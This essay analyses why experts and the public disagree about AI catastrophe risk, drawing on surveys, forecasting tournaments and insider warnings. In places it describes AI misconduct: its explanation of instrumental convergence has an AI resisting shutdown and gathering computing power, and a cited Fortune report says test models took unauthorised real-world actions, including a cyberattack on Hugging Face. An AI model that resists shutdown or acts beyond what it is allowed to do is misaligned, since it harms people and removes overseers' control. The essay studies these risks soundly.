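| Probability of an AI catastrophe | Unclear | No, the questions, dates and samples differ |

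The German ratings suggest the public would give the higher probability of an AI catastrophe, while the 2026 forecasts of a smaller disaster suggest the experts would. To settle the question, researchers would have to ask representative samples of both groups about the same outcome by the same date, and have half of each group answer in percentages and half in odds.

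## What separates worried from unworried AI experts?

AI experts' estimates of the chance that AI will destroy humanity range from nearly 0 to nearly 100%. Field (2025) gives two extremes in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance at 99%, while Yann LeCun, who helped develop the neural networks behind modern AI, considers it effectively zero. Both men know a lot about AI, so general knowledge of the field can't explain the gap.

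### Tools and agents

Field emailed a survey to 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and 111 replied, about one in ten. Two-thirds of the respondents were academics and 16% worked in industry. Only 9%, or ten people at most, were safety researchers, and most of those came from an AI safety fellowship programme that also funded the survey.

Respondents rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The table shows the average ratings for five of them. "AGI" means AI that is better than the best human scientists at scientific and technical research.

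| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation and control | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

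Field found two clusters of opinion. People who saw future AI as a controllable tool tended to believe that it would have no goals of its own, its users could switch it off, and others exaggerated the danger. People who saw it as an uncontrollable agent expected it to try to preserve itself and wanted researchers to take catastrophe seriously.

Many experts don't fit neatly into either cluster. About 77% of respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are overstated, so at least 20% agreed with both.

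The three professions also hardly differed on whether advanced AI will develop a drive for self-preservation. They differed much more on whether people could still turn it off. Similarly, Swedish nuclear experts thought nuclear waste would stay dangerous for longer than the public thought, but they trusted engineers to contain it.

### Missing knowledge or missing vocabulary?

Field also asked how well respondents knew certain terms from AI safety. One was instrumental convergence, the tendency of intelligent agents to pursue certain subgoals, such as self-preservation, whatever their main goal is. An AI whose only goal is to design a better battery would still have reason to resist shutdown, since it can't finish the design if it is switched off, and to acquire computers, since more computing power would help. This idea is central to many arguments that AI could escape human control, but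 63% of respondents had never heard of the term or had only heard of it.

Respondents who knew the term better were less likely to think that catastrophic risks are overstated. Field suggests that some experts are sceptical because they don't know the research, not because they have considered it and disagree. But worry could also lead to familiarity, since people who are already worried about AI have more reason to read about AI safety and would pick up its vocabulary.

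The correlation was only −0.23, and the few safety researchers could have produced most of it. They presumably knew the term, and they strongly disagreed that the risks are overstated. If they all knew the term well, and knowledge and opinion were unrelated among everyone else, the whole sample would still show a correlation of about −0.2.

People can also accept an idea without knowing its name. About half the respondents (51%) expected advanced AI to develop drives for self-preservation and control. Even if that group included everyone who knew more than the term itself, at least 14% of all respondents accepted much of the idea without knowing safety researchers' name for it.

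If experts are unworried because they don't know the arguments for AI risk, reading those arguments should worry them more. Field randomly assigned each respondent one of four short passages. Three were warnings about advanced technology, and the fourth was a news article about AI that mentioned neither AGI nor extinction. Opinions barely moved, and Field could not detect a difference between the passages' effects. This is only weak evidence against the ignorance explanation, because each passage took less than five minutes to read and only 87 people continued past it.

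### An hour at Harvard

A longer presentation had more effect, though on a different audience. At the Harvard event in March 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued for 13 minutes that sufficiently advanced AI threatens human extinction. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising objections, and then the audience asked questions.

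In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Soares and Kestin report that the average estimated probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9% among the 89 people whose answers they could match. Of these, 29 raised their estimates, 6 lowered them, and 54 did not change them.

People who knew little about the arguments beforehand raised their estimates most, by an average of 12 points. Those who had heard a great deal about them raised theirs by an average of 3. None of the ten who described their familiarity as expert-level raised their estimate, and two lowered it.

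Listeners familiar with the subject may have changed their estimates less because they had already taken the arguments into account, or because they noticed weaknesses that newcomers missed. Before the event, familiarity was not clearly related to people's estimates. This differs from Field's result, perhaps because everyone in the room had chosen to attend a talk about AI and extinction.

The study shows that an hour of argument can make interested newcomers more worried, at least immediately afterward, but it can't show that they became more accurate. A skilled speaker on the other side might have lowered the same people's estimates, and the study included no such talk for comparison. The newcomers also became more confident in their answers, although nothing they heard had been tested against an outcome. Some may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker, who was also one of the two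 people measuring the talk's effect.

### Four months of argument

Participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had much longer to change their minds. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 specialists and superforecasters to estimate the chances of various disasters and explain their reasoning to one another, and it paid bonuses for persuasive arguments. The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period.

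| Median estimate for 2100 | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes a catastrophe | 12% | 2.13% |
| AI causes human extinction | 3% | 0.38% |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |

The specialists in the first two rows worked on AI, and those in the last two came from all the fields in the tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the two groups were furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war. People who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for nuclear weapons and engineered diseases. As with the toxicologists, some of the variation between people seems to come from a general tendency to expect harm.

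Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither side materially changed the other's views. They suggest that when no outcome will soon prove people wrong, people look for evidence that confirms what they already think. They note as evidence that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years, and overestimated how worried others were.

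The first observation has an innocent explanation, since someone who thinks that only a much more capable AI could kill everyone *should* give unusual forecasts for 2100 and ordinary ones for 2024. The second is harder to excuse because it is a mistake about other people in the same tournament. But the superforecasters did not change their minds either, so stubbornness can't explain why one group gave higher estimates than the other.

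The format may have been partly to blame. In a comment under the announcement, one participant recalls hastily written notes and waits of more than a week for feedback.

The specialists were also an unusual sample. About 42% of them, but only 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, which tries to find the most effective ways of doing good and has long treated AI as a major danger. According to another comment under the announcement, about half of the specialists dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, and those who stayed may have cared more about the subject.

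### Which group was better at predicting AI?

By mid-2025, the Forecasting Research Institute could check 38 of the tournament's 172 questions against what had happened. Its *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to the AI results that occurred.

| What AI achieved | Specialists' probability | Superforecasters' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
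| Score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, but the superforecasters did so by more. The specialists gave each of the four results between two and four times the probability that the superforecasters did. If the results had been independent, the full set would have been about 65 times as likely on the specialists' forecasts. But the same general improvement in AI lay behind all four, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to four.

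The specialists may have done better because they understood AI, or because specialists expect rapid progress in any technology they study. The green technology questions give some support to the second explanation. The specialists expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters expected $4.50. It cost $7.50. Both groups also overestimated the growth of machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air, and the specialists' error was larger.

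Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, but the typical individual in either group did no better than if they had simply predicted that nothing would change. The institute also found no correlation between people's accuracy on these questions and their estimates of long-term risk.

The check therefore gives little reason to prefer either group's estimate of extinction. Forecasters can learn from predicting test scores because they find out within a few years whether they were right, but they get no such feedback on extinction. The superforecasters' errors weaken one reason for calm, the belief that AI will improve slowly, but not the belief that people will be able to control AI when it does improve.

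### What would change their minds?

In April and May 2023 the institute tried again with fewer people and more discussion. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes this adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. It had 11 "skeptics", nine of them superforecasters, and 11 "concerned" participants, made up of safety researchers and other researchers who knew about AI. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project, recommended many of the concerned group.

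Over eight weeks, the typical skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the typical concerned participant spent 31. They read, argued online, and held video calls in which each had to summarise the other's view. The concerned group's median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the skeptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Little of this small convergence came from the debate. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4.

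The size of the gap is weak evidence about AI experts in general, because the researchers recruited people who disagreed strongly. The reasons for the gap are more informative. Rosenberg and colleagues found that the two groups could summarise each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding was not the main cause. Both groups also expected powerful AI to arrive. The median skeptic gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically important mental work by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%.

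The two groups disagreed about what would happen next and how fast. The concerned group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the skeptics expected this in 2450. The groups gave fairly similar chances that AI would cause a very bad outcome within the next thousand years, such as extinction, the loss of half the population, or widespread misery. The medians were 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the skeptics.

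The definition of existential catastrophe widened the gap a little. It covered extinction and a collapse lasting at least a million years, but not a future in which billions of people live permanently under AI control. When the researchers asked about an AI disaster that kills more than 60% of humanity, the skeptics' median rose to 1% and the concerned group's was 32%, so most of the disagreement remained.

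#### Looking for a decisive test

The participants also looked for events before 2030 that would change their estimates. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would report that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Such a report would worry the skeptics, and its absence would reassure the concerned group. But on average, the participants expected that learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair of one skeptic and one concerned participant only from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points.

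A forecaster can't expect a test to change their mind in a particular direction, which helps explain why the expected effect is so small. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of a concerned person who starts at 25% and would drop to 6.2% if some reassuring event happened. If the event has a 20% chance, its absence must raise the estimate to 29.7%, because 0.2 × 6.2 + 0.8 × 29.7 = 25. This person will therefore most likely become slightly more worried.

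AI systems have since done something close to what the skeptics asked to see. Fortune (2026) reports that models in internal tests at Anthropic and OpenAI took unauthorised actions in the real world, including a cyberattack on the AI company Hugging Face. Breaking out of a test is easier than continuing to run while people try to shut the system down, so a skeptic could remain unconvinced without being inconsistent. The institute could ask the same 22 people again to find out whether the skeptics have changed their minds.

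Some of the disagreement came from general views about the world rather than views about AI. The skeptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted arguments with many steps. The concerned group reasoned from the many less intelligent species that went extinct because humans arrived. Both starting points are reasonable, and no single event before 2030 is likely to show which one fits AI better.

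### Worried about what?

Worried experts don't all fear the same thing. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* is a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. It had 272 participants and ran for three rounds between September and November 2025.

The five risks they rated as most severe over the next five years were dangerous capabilities, competition between developers, weapons and cyberattacks, concentration of power, and false information. The order means little, since the average scores ranged only from 3.44 to 3.49 on a five-point scale. "Dangerous capabilities" includes an AI's ability to deceive people or spread copies of itself, whether the harm comes from criminals, an AI with the wrong goals, or an accident.

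The experts were also divided when they chose the three risks that concerned them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, but only 26.8% of experts chose it. If everyone had picked three of the 24 risks at random, about 12.5% would have chosen each one.

Several of these dangers don't require AI to have goals of its own. A government could use a perfectly obedient AI to design a weapon or to keep itself in power. An expert can think of AI as a controllable tool and still be very worried about who will control it. One of Field's respondents thought corporations using AI unethically were a more pressing danger than an AI destroying humanity.

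The Delphi study can't show how many AI experts are worried. Participants needed experience or publications in AI risk, governance or related work, and some nominated themselves. The researchers acknowledge that such people may be more concerned than other experts. Participants also rated the severity of risks only in their own specialties, which they may have chosen because those risks seemed serious.

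### Who chooses to work on safety?

The same problem affects any poll of safety researchers. Suppose 100 of 1,000 AI researchers conclude that the chance of AI destroying humanity is above 20%. If half of those 100 move into safety research, along with 10 of the other 900, 83% of the safety researchers will hold a view that only 10% of the original group held.

Agreement among safety researchers is weak evidence that studying AI safety leads people to worry, because many of them were worried before they started. They also have a stake in the answer, since a safety researcher who decided that the danger was negligible would be arguing that their own job was unnecessary. Neither point shows that they are wrong, and the people who looked at the question most carefully may have been the ones who became worried and changed jobs.

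People who build AI have the opposite stake, and often a larger one. They profit from the technology and are responsible for managing its risks, and Sjöberg found that experts in that position play down danger. Industry toxicologists were less inclined than academics to believe that substances that cause cancer in animals threaten people, and Pew found that AI experts at private companies trusted the industry more than those at universities did. In Field's survey, though, industry respondents were only slightly more likely than academics to call catastrophic risks overstated, and because fewer than 20 respondents came from industry, that difference could easily be chance.

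Selection can also make builders look calmer than they were. If the most frightened employees resign, the average worry among those who remain falls even if nobody changes their mind. Companies influence who stays, too. According to Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026), in February 2026 OpenAI dismantled a team it had created to ensure that advanced AI benefits humanity.

### Alarm inside the AI companies

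Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources for the news site Axios. She reported that many Anthropic and OpenAI employees no longer believed their companies' most powerful internal models could be released safely. If employers' interests were the main influence on experts' judgments, staff at the leading AI companies should be among the least worried people in the field.

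Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) describes public warnings by three Anthropic researchers that September. One of them, Jacob Coxon, had just resigned. He wrote that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that executives express more fear in private than to the press. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's research on alignment (making AI pursue the goals people intend), agreed with him.

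These employees may know something that outsiders don't, because they have used models that nobody else has seen. NASA's engineers likewise gave higher estimates of the shuttle's risk than their managers did, and the flight record supported the engineers. But Fortune's coverage of the warnings includes the claim that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are", which is the opposite of the pattern at NASA. If true, this is hard to explain by self-interest, since senior staff usually have the most to lose if a company can't sell its product.

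Sceptics reply that the warnings help the companies. Calling a model too powerful to release makes it sound worth investing in, and a large company may be able to afford strict regulation more easily than its smaller rivals. The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks, then releasing bigger models* points out that within a fortnight both companies published warnings, released their most powerful models yet, and confidentially filed to sell shares to the public. Sceptics argue that people who thought their product might kill everyone would not be hurrying to improve it.

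That behaviour doesn't prove the fear is fake. Fortune also reports the explanation that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. Someone who believes a dangerous technology is coming anyway could sincerely want to build it first, although this belief is convenient for anyone who profits from building it.

The companies also had reasons to sound reassuring. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) describes them trying to convince investors that their businesses were sound while assuring governments that their models did not pose unacceptable risks. A report that staff consider the best models too dangerous to sell works against both aims. Marketing therefore explains official warnings about AI in general better than it explains a resignation or a leak about a particular model. Coxon's denial that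 his warning was a marketing stunt proves little, but giving up his job is better evidence of sincerity than a written statement.

Sincere employees can still be mistaken, and nobody knows how typical these employees are. Two dozen sources are a small fraction of the two companies' staff, and reporters writing about alarm look for people who are alarmed. Some of the employees who gave warnings are safety researchers, who may have joined because they were already worried. An anonymous survey of everyone at these companies, including the engineers and salespeople who don't work on safety, would show how widely the fear is shared. Repeating the survey after each new model would also show whether employees become more worried after using the model, which selection alone could not explain.

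## Whose estimates of AI catastrophe would the psychometric findings discredit?

Employees who warn about their own companies' AI models may be sincere but wrong. Some critics attribute the mistake to psychology, arguing that AI catastrophe has the qualities that make a hazard frightening, so people would fear it whether or not it was likely. If they are right, the warnings reflect how people react to such hazards and are not evidence about AI.

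### Who makes the argument, and who answers it

The psychologist Steven Pinker made a well-known version of this argument in an essay adapted from his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*. Nobody can replay history thousands of times and count the disasters, so he regards any probability of doom as a report of someone's confidence. He thinks these estimates tend to be too high because frightening events come easily to mind, bad news gets more attention than good, and people who predict disaster seem serious. He compares annihilation by AI to the Y2K bug, a programming shortcut that many experts feared would crash computers around the world on 1 January 2000. Little went wrong, even in countries that had hardly prepared.

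Other critics put more emphasis on stories. Agar and Vilaça (2025), in *On Artificial Superintelligence and the Problem of Charismatic Extinction Threats*, argue that some dangers attract more attention than others, much as tigers attract more attention than endangered mole-rats. Their main example of an attention-grabbing danger is Skynet, the computer that tries to exterminate humanity in the *Terminator* films. They distinguish worry that rises because of new evidence from worry that rises for other reasons, such as a good film. They think ChatGPT gave people grounds to worry a bit more about AI, but that some of the extra worry had other causes.

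In Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026), Ben Landau-Taylor argues that "the demand for techno-apocalypses is much greater than the supply". He dates the popular fear that technology would destroy civilisation to the years after the First World War, when politicians expected bombers to do it. The fear later moved to nuclear fallout, overpopulation, pollution, nuclear winter, global warming and now AI. In his account, careful thinkers describe a disaster that is possible in principle, popularisers turn it into a vivid story about the next decade or two, and the caveats disappear. People lose interest after 20 or 30 years.

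*Red teaming existential risk from AI* attributes fear of AI to novelty, and likens it to earlier fears of nuclear fission and genetic engineering. In *The Psychology of AI Doom*, an October 2024 letter in the newsletter The Batch, the AI researcher Andrew Ng attributes it to rewards, arguing that warnings bring attention, interest investors and encourage governments to burden competitors with rules. He says that people who start with mild warnings get praise for them, become more alarmist, and then feel they have to stay consistent.

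Most of these critics admit that psychology can't settle the question. Landau-Taylor says people should judge each prediction on its technical merits, Agar and Vilaça say they offer no estimate of the danger, and Ng says arguments about substance carry the most weight. James Lewis is less careful in *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, written for the Washington think tank CSIS. He says the question about people who warn of extinction is "not whether they are right, since they are not", but why they say it. This assumes they are wrong, but a psychological explanation of an error is useful only once someone has shown that there is an error.

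Eliezer Yudkowsky had made this reply years earlier, in *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks* (2006). Yudkowsky helped found what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and is probably the best-known advocate of the view that advanced AI would kill everyone. He reviewed dozens of experiments on bias but warned readers not to use the findings against their opponents, because every uncomfortable truth will resemble at least one psychological error. He points out that a critic might call a novel about an asteroid strike hysterical, but estimating the probability of a strike requires astronomy and the historical record. The reply is correct, although he has an obvious interest in making it.

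Campaigners use the same psychology against sceptics. PauseAI, a group that wants to halt the development of advanced AI, argues in *Psychology of x-risk* that people dismiss the danger because the world has never ended before and because they want to believe that someone sensible is in charge. People can use this kind of explanation to dismiss almost any opinion about AI catastrophe.

To test the argument against worried people, it helps to write it out:

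1. People overestimate the probability of dreaded and novel hazards.
2. AI catastrophe is dreaded and novel.
3. This group's estimate of AI catastrophe comes from that tendency.
4. We should therefore discount this group's estimate.

### Do people overestimate the hazards they dread?

Psychometric surveys show that people give higher risk ratings to hazards they dread, but a higher rating does not necessarily mean that they overestimate the probability of harm. Suppose two people both know that a factory has a 1 in 10,000 chance of exploding this year. One may still rate it as twice as risky as the other does, because an explosion would kill children at the school next door.

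The evidence on novelty is even weaker. In Fox-Glassman and Weber's survey, people gave *lower* risk ratings to hazards that scored higher on unknown risk. Sjöberg concludes from several decades of studies that novelty matters little in risk perception. He thinks dread also explains little, and that researchers have not measured it properly.

Studies that asked people to estimate numbers of deaths provide better support, because people greatly overestimated deaths from rare causes such as botulism. News coverage seems to be part of the reason. Yudkowsky cites a 1979 study by Combs and Slovic, who found that people's errors about causes of death correlated at 0.85 and 0.89 with how selectively two newspapers reported those deaths. But newspapers report actual deaths from botulism, whereas human extinction has never happened, so people can't remember examples of it.

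People may *underestimate* disasters that they have never seen. Yudkowsky describes research from 1962 in which people living on flood plains seemed to treat the worst flood they had experienced as the worst that could happen. In *Car Crashes and Mass Extinction Events* (2016), Peter Sandman argues that people find it hard to think of something as both terrible and very unlikely, so they focus on one or the other and either panic or shrug. He thinks they tend to round a disaster's probability down to zero if it is far bigger than anything they have heard of. Wiener's *The Tragedy of the Uncommons* (2016) likewise suggests that people neglect rare catastrophes because no examples come to mind, and that experts worry about them more than the public does.

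Nobody can show that people underestimate the risk of extinction either, because there is no true rate to compare their answers with. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out that no standard method exists for calculating the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI. Sandman describes how an assumption about extinction came to be reported as an estimate. A British government review of the economics of climate change had assumed a 0.1% chance of human extinction each year, purely for use in a model. This implies a 9.5% chance over a century, which nobody had ever estimated. A 2016 report on global risks presented the assumption as an estimate, and *The Atlantic* then told readers they were over five times as likely to die in an extinction event as in a car crash. The report's writers admitted the mistake, and the magazine corrected its article.

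Researchers can tell that some estimates are wrong without knowing the true rate, because the estimates contradict each other. In an experiment by Tversky and Kahneman, professional forecasters judged how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group judged how likely it was that this would happen and that Russia would also invade Poland. The second group gave higher probabilities, although two events can't be more likely to happen together than one of them is to happen at all. The AI Impacts survey found a similar contradiction, since respondents gave a higher probability of catastrophe when the question named loss of control as the cause.

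So a vivid story about AI probably raises people's estimates. But the contradiction doesn't show which answer is closer to the truth, since researchers who gave the lower figure may have forgotten some of the ways things could go wrong.

Yudkowsky points out that detailed reassurance can mislead people in the same way. A longer list of precautions sounds more comforting, but if safety depends on all of them working, each extra one makes safety less likely. Suppose a company says its AI will be safe because five precautions will work, and each has a 90% chance of working. If safety depends on all five and they are independent, the chance that the AI will be safe is only 0.9^5, or about 59%.

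### Does the dread come first?

AI catastrophe fits the description of a dreaded hazard, since it would be deadly, involuntary and uncontrollable. The bias argument also requires that people feel this dread and that the feeling raises their estimates. *The Threats of Artificial Intelligence Scale (TAI)* (2020), which presents a questionnaire on how threatening people find AI, draws on a psychological theory that people become afraid when they judge that something threatens them and that they could do little about it. On this theory, someone who studies AI and concludes that nobody could control it will feel dread because of that conclusion. The dread might then push their estimate up further, but a survey that measures both at once can't show which caused the other.

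It isn't even clear that people feel much dread. Yudkowsky observed that people who would be horrified to hear that their child had cancer discuss the end of humanity calmly. He admits this is only an anecdote.

Dread is also a poor guide to which dangers are real. Lewis thinks nuclear war is the one technological danger that has truly threatened civilisation, and that it taught people to expect others. Landau-Taylor lists it among the apocalypses that people wrongly expected, and says experts have no widely accepted case that it would end civilisation. Both think people have an appetite for stories of doom, but to settle their disagreement about nuclear war they would need evidence about bombs, smoke and harvests.

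Landau-Taylor's list of failed predictions is better evidence against AI catastrophe than dread is, because a kind of prediction that keeps failing deserves less trust. But the list is too short to show how much less. If ten predictions of doom each had a 5% chance of coming true, there would still be a 60% chance that all ten would fail. Some of the predictions may also have failed because people acted on them. Landau-Taylor credits much of the progress on pollution to filters, better landfills and the replacement of ozone-destroying chemicals, and says governments required many of these improvements.

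### The public

The bias argument seems to fit the public best. Most people have never studied the arguments about AI catastrophe, but nearly everyone has heard of the *Terminator*. Brauner and colleagues cite a study that linked fear of AI to neuroticism, a tendency to feel anxious and upset, in China and Germany. People's fears are also easy to change. SciTechDaily describes an experiment in which Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi gave people different texts about AI. Those who read about threats to humanity's existence became more afraid of them.

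Yet the people in that experiment were much more worried about present problems, such as biased decisions and lost jobs, than about a future catastrophe. If dread controlled their worries, they should have worried most about extinction. The University of Zurich reports that reading about extinction did not make them less alert to present harms. This counts against a fear that Pinker shares with Agar and Vilaça, that people have a limited capacity for worry and will waste it on killer robots. But the experiment compared different worries about AI, while Agar and Vilaça were mainly concerned that people would neglect climate change.

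Ignorance and alarming news don't fully explain the public's worry either. Brauner and colleagues describe a study in which people with more education and more knowledge of ChatGPT saw greater risks in AI. *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects* argues that news coverage often fuels panic about AI, and that extinction gets most of the attention. But Brauner and colleagues also cite an analysis of 30 years of *New York Times* articles, which found that coverage of AI was more positive than negative. That analysis was published in 2017, so it doesn't include coverage since ChatGPT's release.

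Some laypeople may worry about AI because experts have told them to, which is how most people learn about most dangers. This is a sensible reason to worry, but their opinions then add no new evidence. If a thousand people think AI is dangerous because they all heard the same researcher say so, there is still only one judgment to assess.

The public's estimates therefore deserve little weight, mainly because few people have studied the question and their answers about extinction can change enormously with the wording, rather than because of dread. Low answers are as unreliable as high ones, so a poll in which most people called extinction from AI impossible would not be evidence that it is.

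### Safety researchers

The psychometric findings give much less reason to discount safety researchers' estimates. AI is not novel to people who work on it every day, and in the thirty-hazard study, the experts' risk ratings were unrelated to dread or any of the other qualities.

There are better reasons to doubt safety researchers' estimates. Many of these researchers were worried about AI before they took the job, and many share the outlook of the effective altruism movement. They also spend their careers thinking about how things could go wrong, which may make disaster seem more likely than it is. Doctors looking for a disease can make the same mistake. Yudkowsky cites a 1981 study in which doctors estimated the chance of pneumonia for each of 1,531 patients with coughs. For the patients they were most sure about, their estimates averaged 88%, but fewer than 20% of those patients had pneumonia.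 The doctors may have been erring on the side of caution, because missing a case of pneumonia is worse than ordering an unnecessary X-ray. Safety researchers have the same reason to be cautious, but they have no test comparable to an X-ray that could correct their estimates.

One of Yudkowsky's own forecasts is a reason to be cautious about confident estimates. He once gave a 90% chance that AI would arrive between 2005 and 2025, with 2018 as the most likely year. By 2006 he thought the forecast was gibberish and could not say where he had got the numbers.

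Field also found that safety researchers knew slightly less than other AI experts about some technical topics in machine learning, the method behind modern AI. This matters if their fears depend on mistakes about how AI works, but less if the gaps are in subjects like Markov random fields, a statistical technique that has little to do with whether an AI would let people switch it off.

On the other hand, safety researchers know the arguments best, and many of them test how AI systems behave. Some may have chosen the job because they examined the evidence and found it alarming. The rewards Ng lists fit a company that wants rules for its competitors better than an academic who could earn far more by building AI.

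Landau-Taylor has a subtler complaint about the most careful people in this group. He says they state their assumptions and describe possible scenarios instead of making firm predictions, so nobody can prove them wrong when the disaster doesn't happen. This does make their record hard to check, but someone who thinks a disaster has a 10% chance shouldn't say that it will happen.

People who already worry about AI are more likely to become safety researchers, so the number of worried safety researchers is weak evidence of danger. But this is no reason to dismiss their arguments, whose quality doesn't depend on how many people make them.

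### Other AI researchers

Research on risk perception gives several reasons to expect other AI researchers to see *too little* danger. Sandman points out that people drive without thinking about crashes because driving is familiar, voluntary and under their control. An AI researcher who has run thousands of experiments without harm may feel much the same about AI. People also tend to see less risk in things they like, as the toxicologists did with chemicals, and AI researchers expect much more benefit from AI than the public does.

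Experts' jobs may also affect how they judge risk. Toxicologists in industry trusted alarming results less than those in universities did, and Sjöberg found that experts who manage a risk judge it to be much smaller than the public does. Ng describes himself as strongly in favour of the AI community and of open-source software. He is admirably open about these commitments, but they could still influence his judgment.

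Some AI researchers may also not know the arguments they reject. In Field's survey, 30% of academics had never heard of "the AI alignment problem" or had heard only the name. That term is much more common than "instrumental convergence".

However, the same academics all knew something about machine learning algorithms, and such knowledge can correct fears that come from misunderstanding what AI can do. Their field has also had periods of excitement when specialists wrongly thought human-level AI was close. When Field asked whether existing methods could produce AI better than the best human scientists, academics' agreement averaged 2.40 on the five-point scale, compared with 3.57 for safety researchers. If the academics are right, a catastrophe is probably further away.

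This is a technical question, so people who build AI should have something useful to say about it. But AI's progress since the survey, including its gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad, has favoured the safety researchers. And researchers can know how to build today's AI without knowing whether people could control a much more capable one. Similarly, Rocketdyne's engineers knew the shuttle's engines well but may still have underestimated how often they would fail.

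Sceptics sometimes cite these researchers' views as evidence. Pinker (2019) defended his view in *A response from Steve Pinker to Salon's hit piece on Enlightenment Now* partly by saying that most AI researchers dismissed the threat. That description looks out of date, given the median estimate of 5% in the 2023 AI Impacts survey. Also, if psychology is a reason to doubt people who worry, Pinker should apply it to people who don't, especially when their work gives them reasons to feel safe.

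Low estimates from AI researchers are therefore less reassuring than you would expect from their technical knowledge. But raising those estimates to correct for bias would be a mistake, because nobody knows how large the bias is, and some of the researchers' calm may be justified.

### What happens when a witness loses credibility

Suppose someone puts the chance of AI catastrophe at 2% before hearing from any expert. How far an expert's testimony should change that estimate depends on the testimony's likelihood ratio, which is the probability of hearing it if the danger is real divided by the probability of hearing it if the danger is not real.

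To use the ratio, we write the starting estimate, or prior, as odds. A probability of 2% means odds of 2 to 98, or 1 to 49. We then multiply these odds by the likelihood ratio to get the new odds. If an expert is three times as likely to warn when the danger is real as when it isn't, a warning changes the odds to 3 to 49, a probability of 3/52, or about 5.8%.

| What the expert does | Chance if the danger is real | Chance if it is not | Likelihood ratio | New estimate |
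|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warns | 60% | 20% | 3 | 5.8% |
| Reassures | 20% | 60% | 1/3 | 0.7% |
| Says nothing | 20% | 20% | 1 | 2% |

Now suppose we learn that the expert is a natural worrier who had a 60% chance of warning us whether or not there was danger. The likelihood ratio is 60/60, or 1, so the warning is not evidence either way and our estimate should return to 2%. It should not fall to 0.7%, because learning that a warning is uninformative is different from being reassured. A warning could lower our estimate below 2% only if the expert were more likely to give it when there was no danger. None of the evidence about bias suggests that any group of experts behaves this way.

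The same reasoning applies to reassurance. If a company's scientist would call its AI safe whether or not it was, we should ignore the statement and raise our estimate from 0.7% back to 2%.

People can reach almost any conclusion they like by questioning only one side's motives. If one expert warns us and another reassures us, each judging independently and as reliable as the expert in the table, their two ratios multiply to 1 and the estimate stays at 2%. It also stays at 2% if we dismiss both as biased. But if we dismiss only the worried expert, it falls to 0.7%, and if we dismiss only the calm one, it rises to 5.8%. Yudkowsky warned that someone who learns about overconfidence and applies the lesson only to opponents ends up worse off than someone who has never heard of it.

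#### Biased witnesses can still be useful

Most experts fall between perfectly reliable and useless. Suppose a safety researcher has a 90% chance of warning us if the danger is real and a 60% chance if it isn't. A warning then has a likelihood ratio of only 1.5, which would raise our estimated probability of the danger from 2% to 3%. Reassurance from the same researcher would be stronger evidence. The researcher has a 10% chance of saying there is nothing to worry about if the danger is real and a 40% chance if it isn't, so the likelihood ratio is 1/4 and our estimate would fall from 2% to 0.5%.

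An engineer who profits from AI might have the opposite bias, with a 10% chance of warning us if the danger is real and a 2% chance if it isn't. A warning from this engineer has a likelihood ratio of 5, which would raise a prior probability of 2% to 9.3%. So an unexpected warning from someone who builds AI can be stronger evidence than another warning from a safety researcher. But if Ng is right that warnings help AI companies, their staff are more likely to warn us even when there is no danger, and the ratio is closer to 1.

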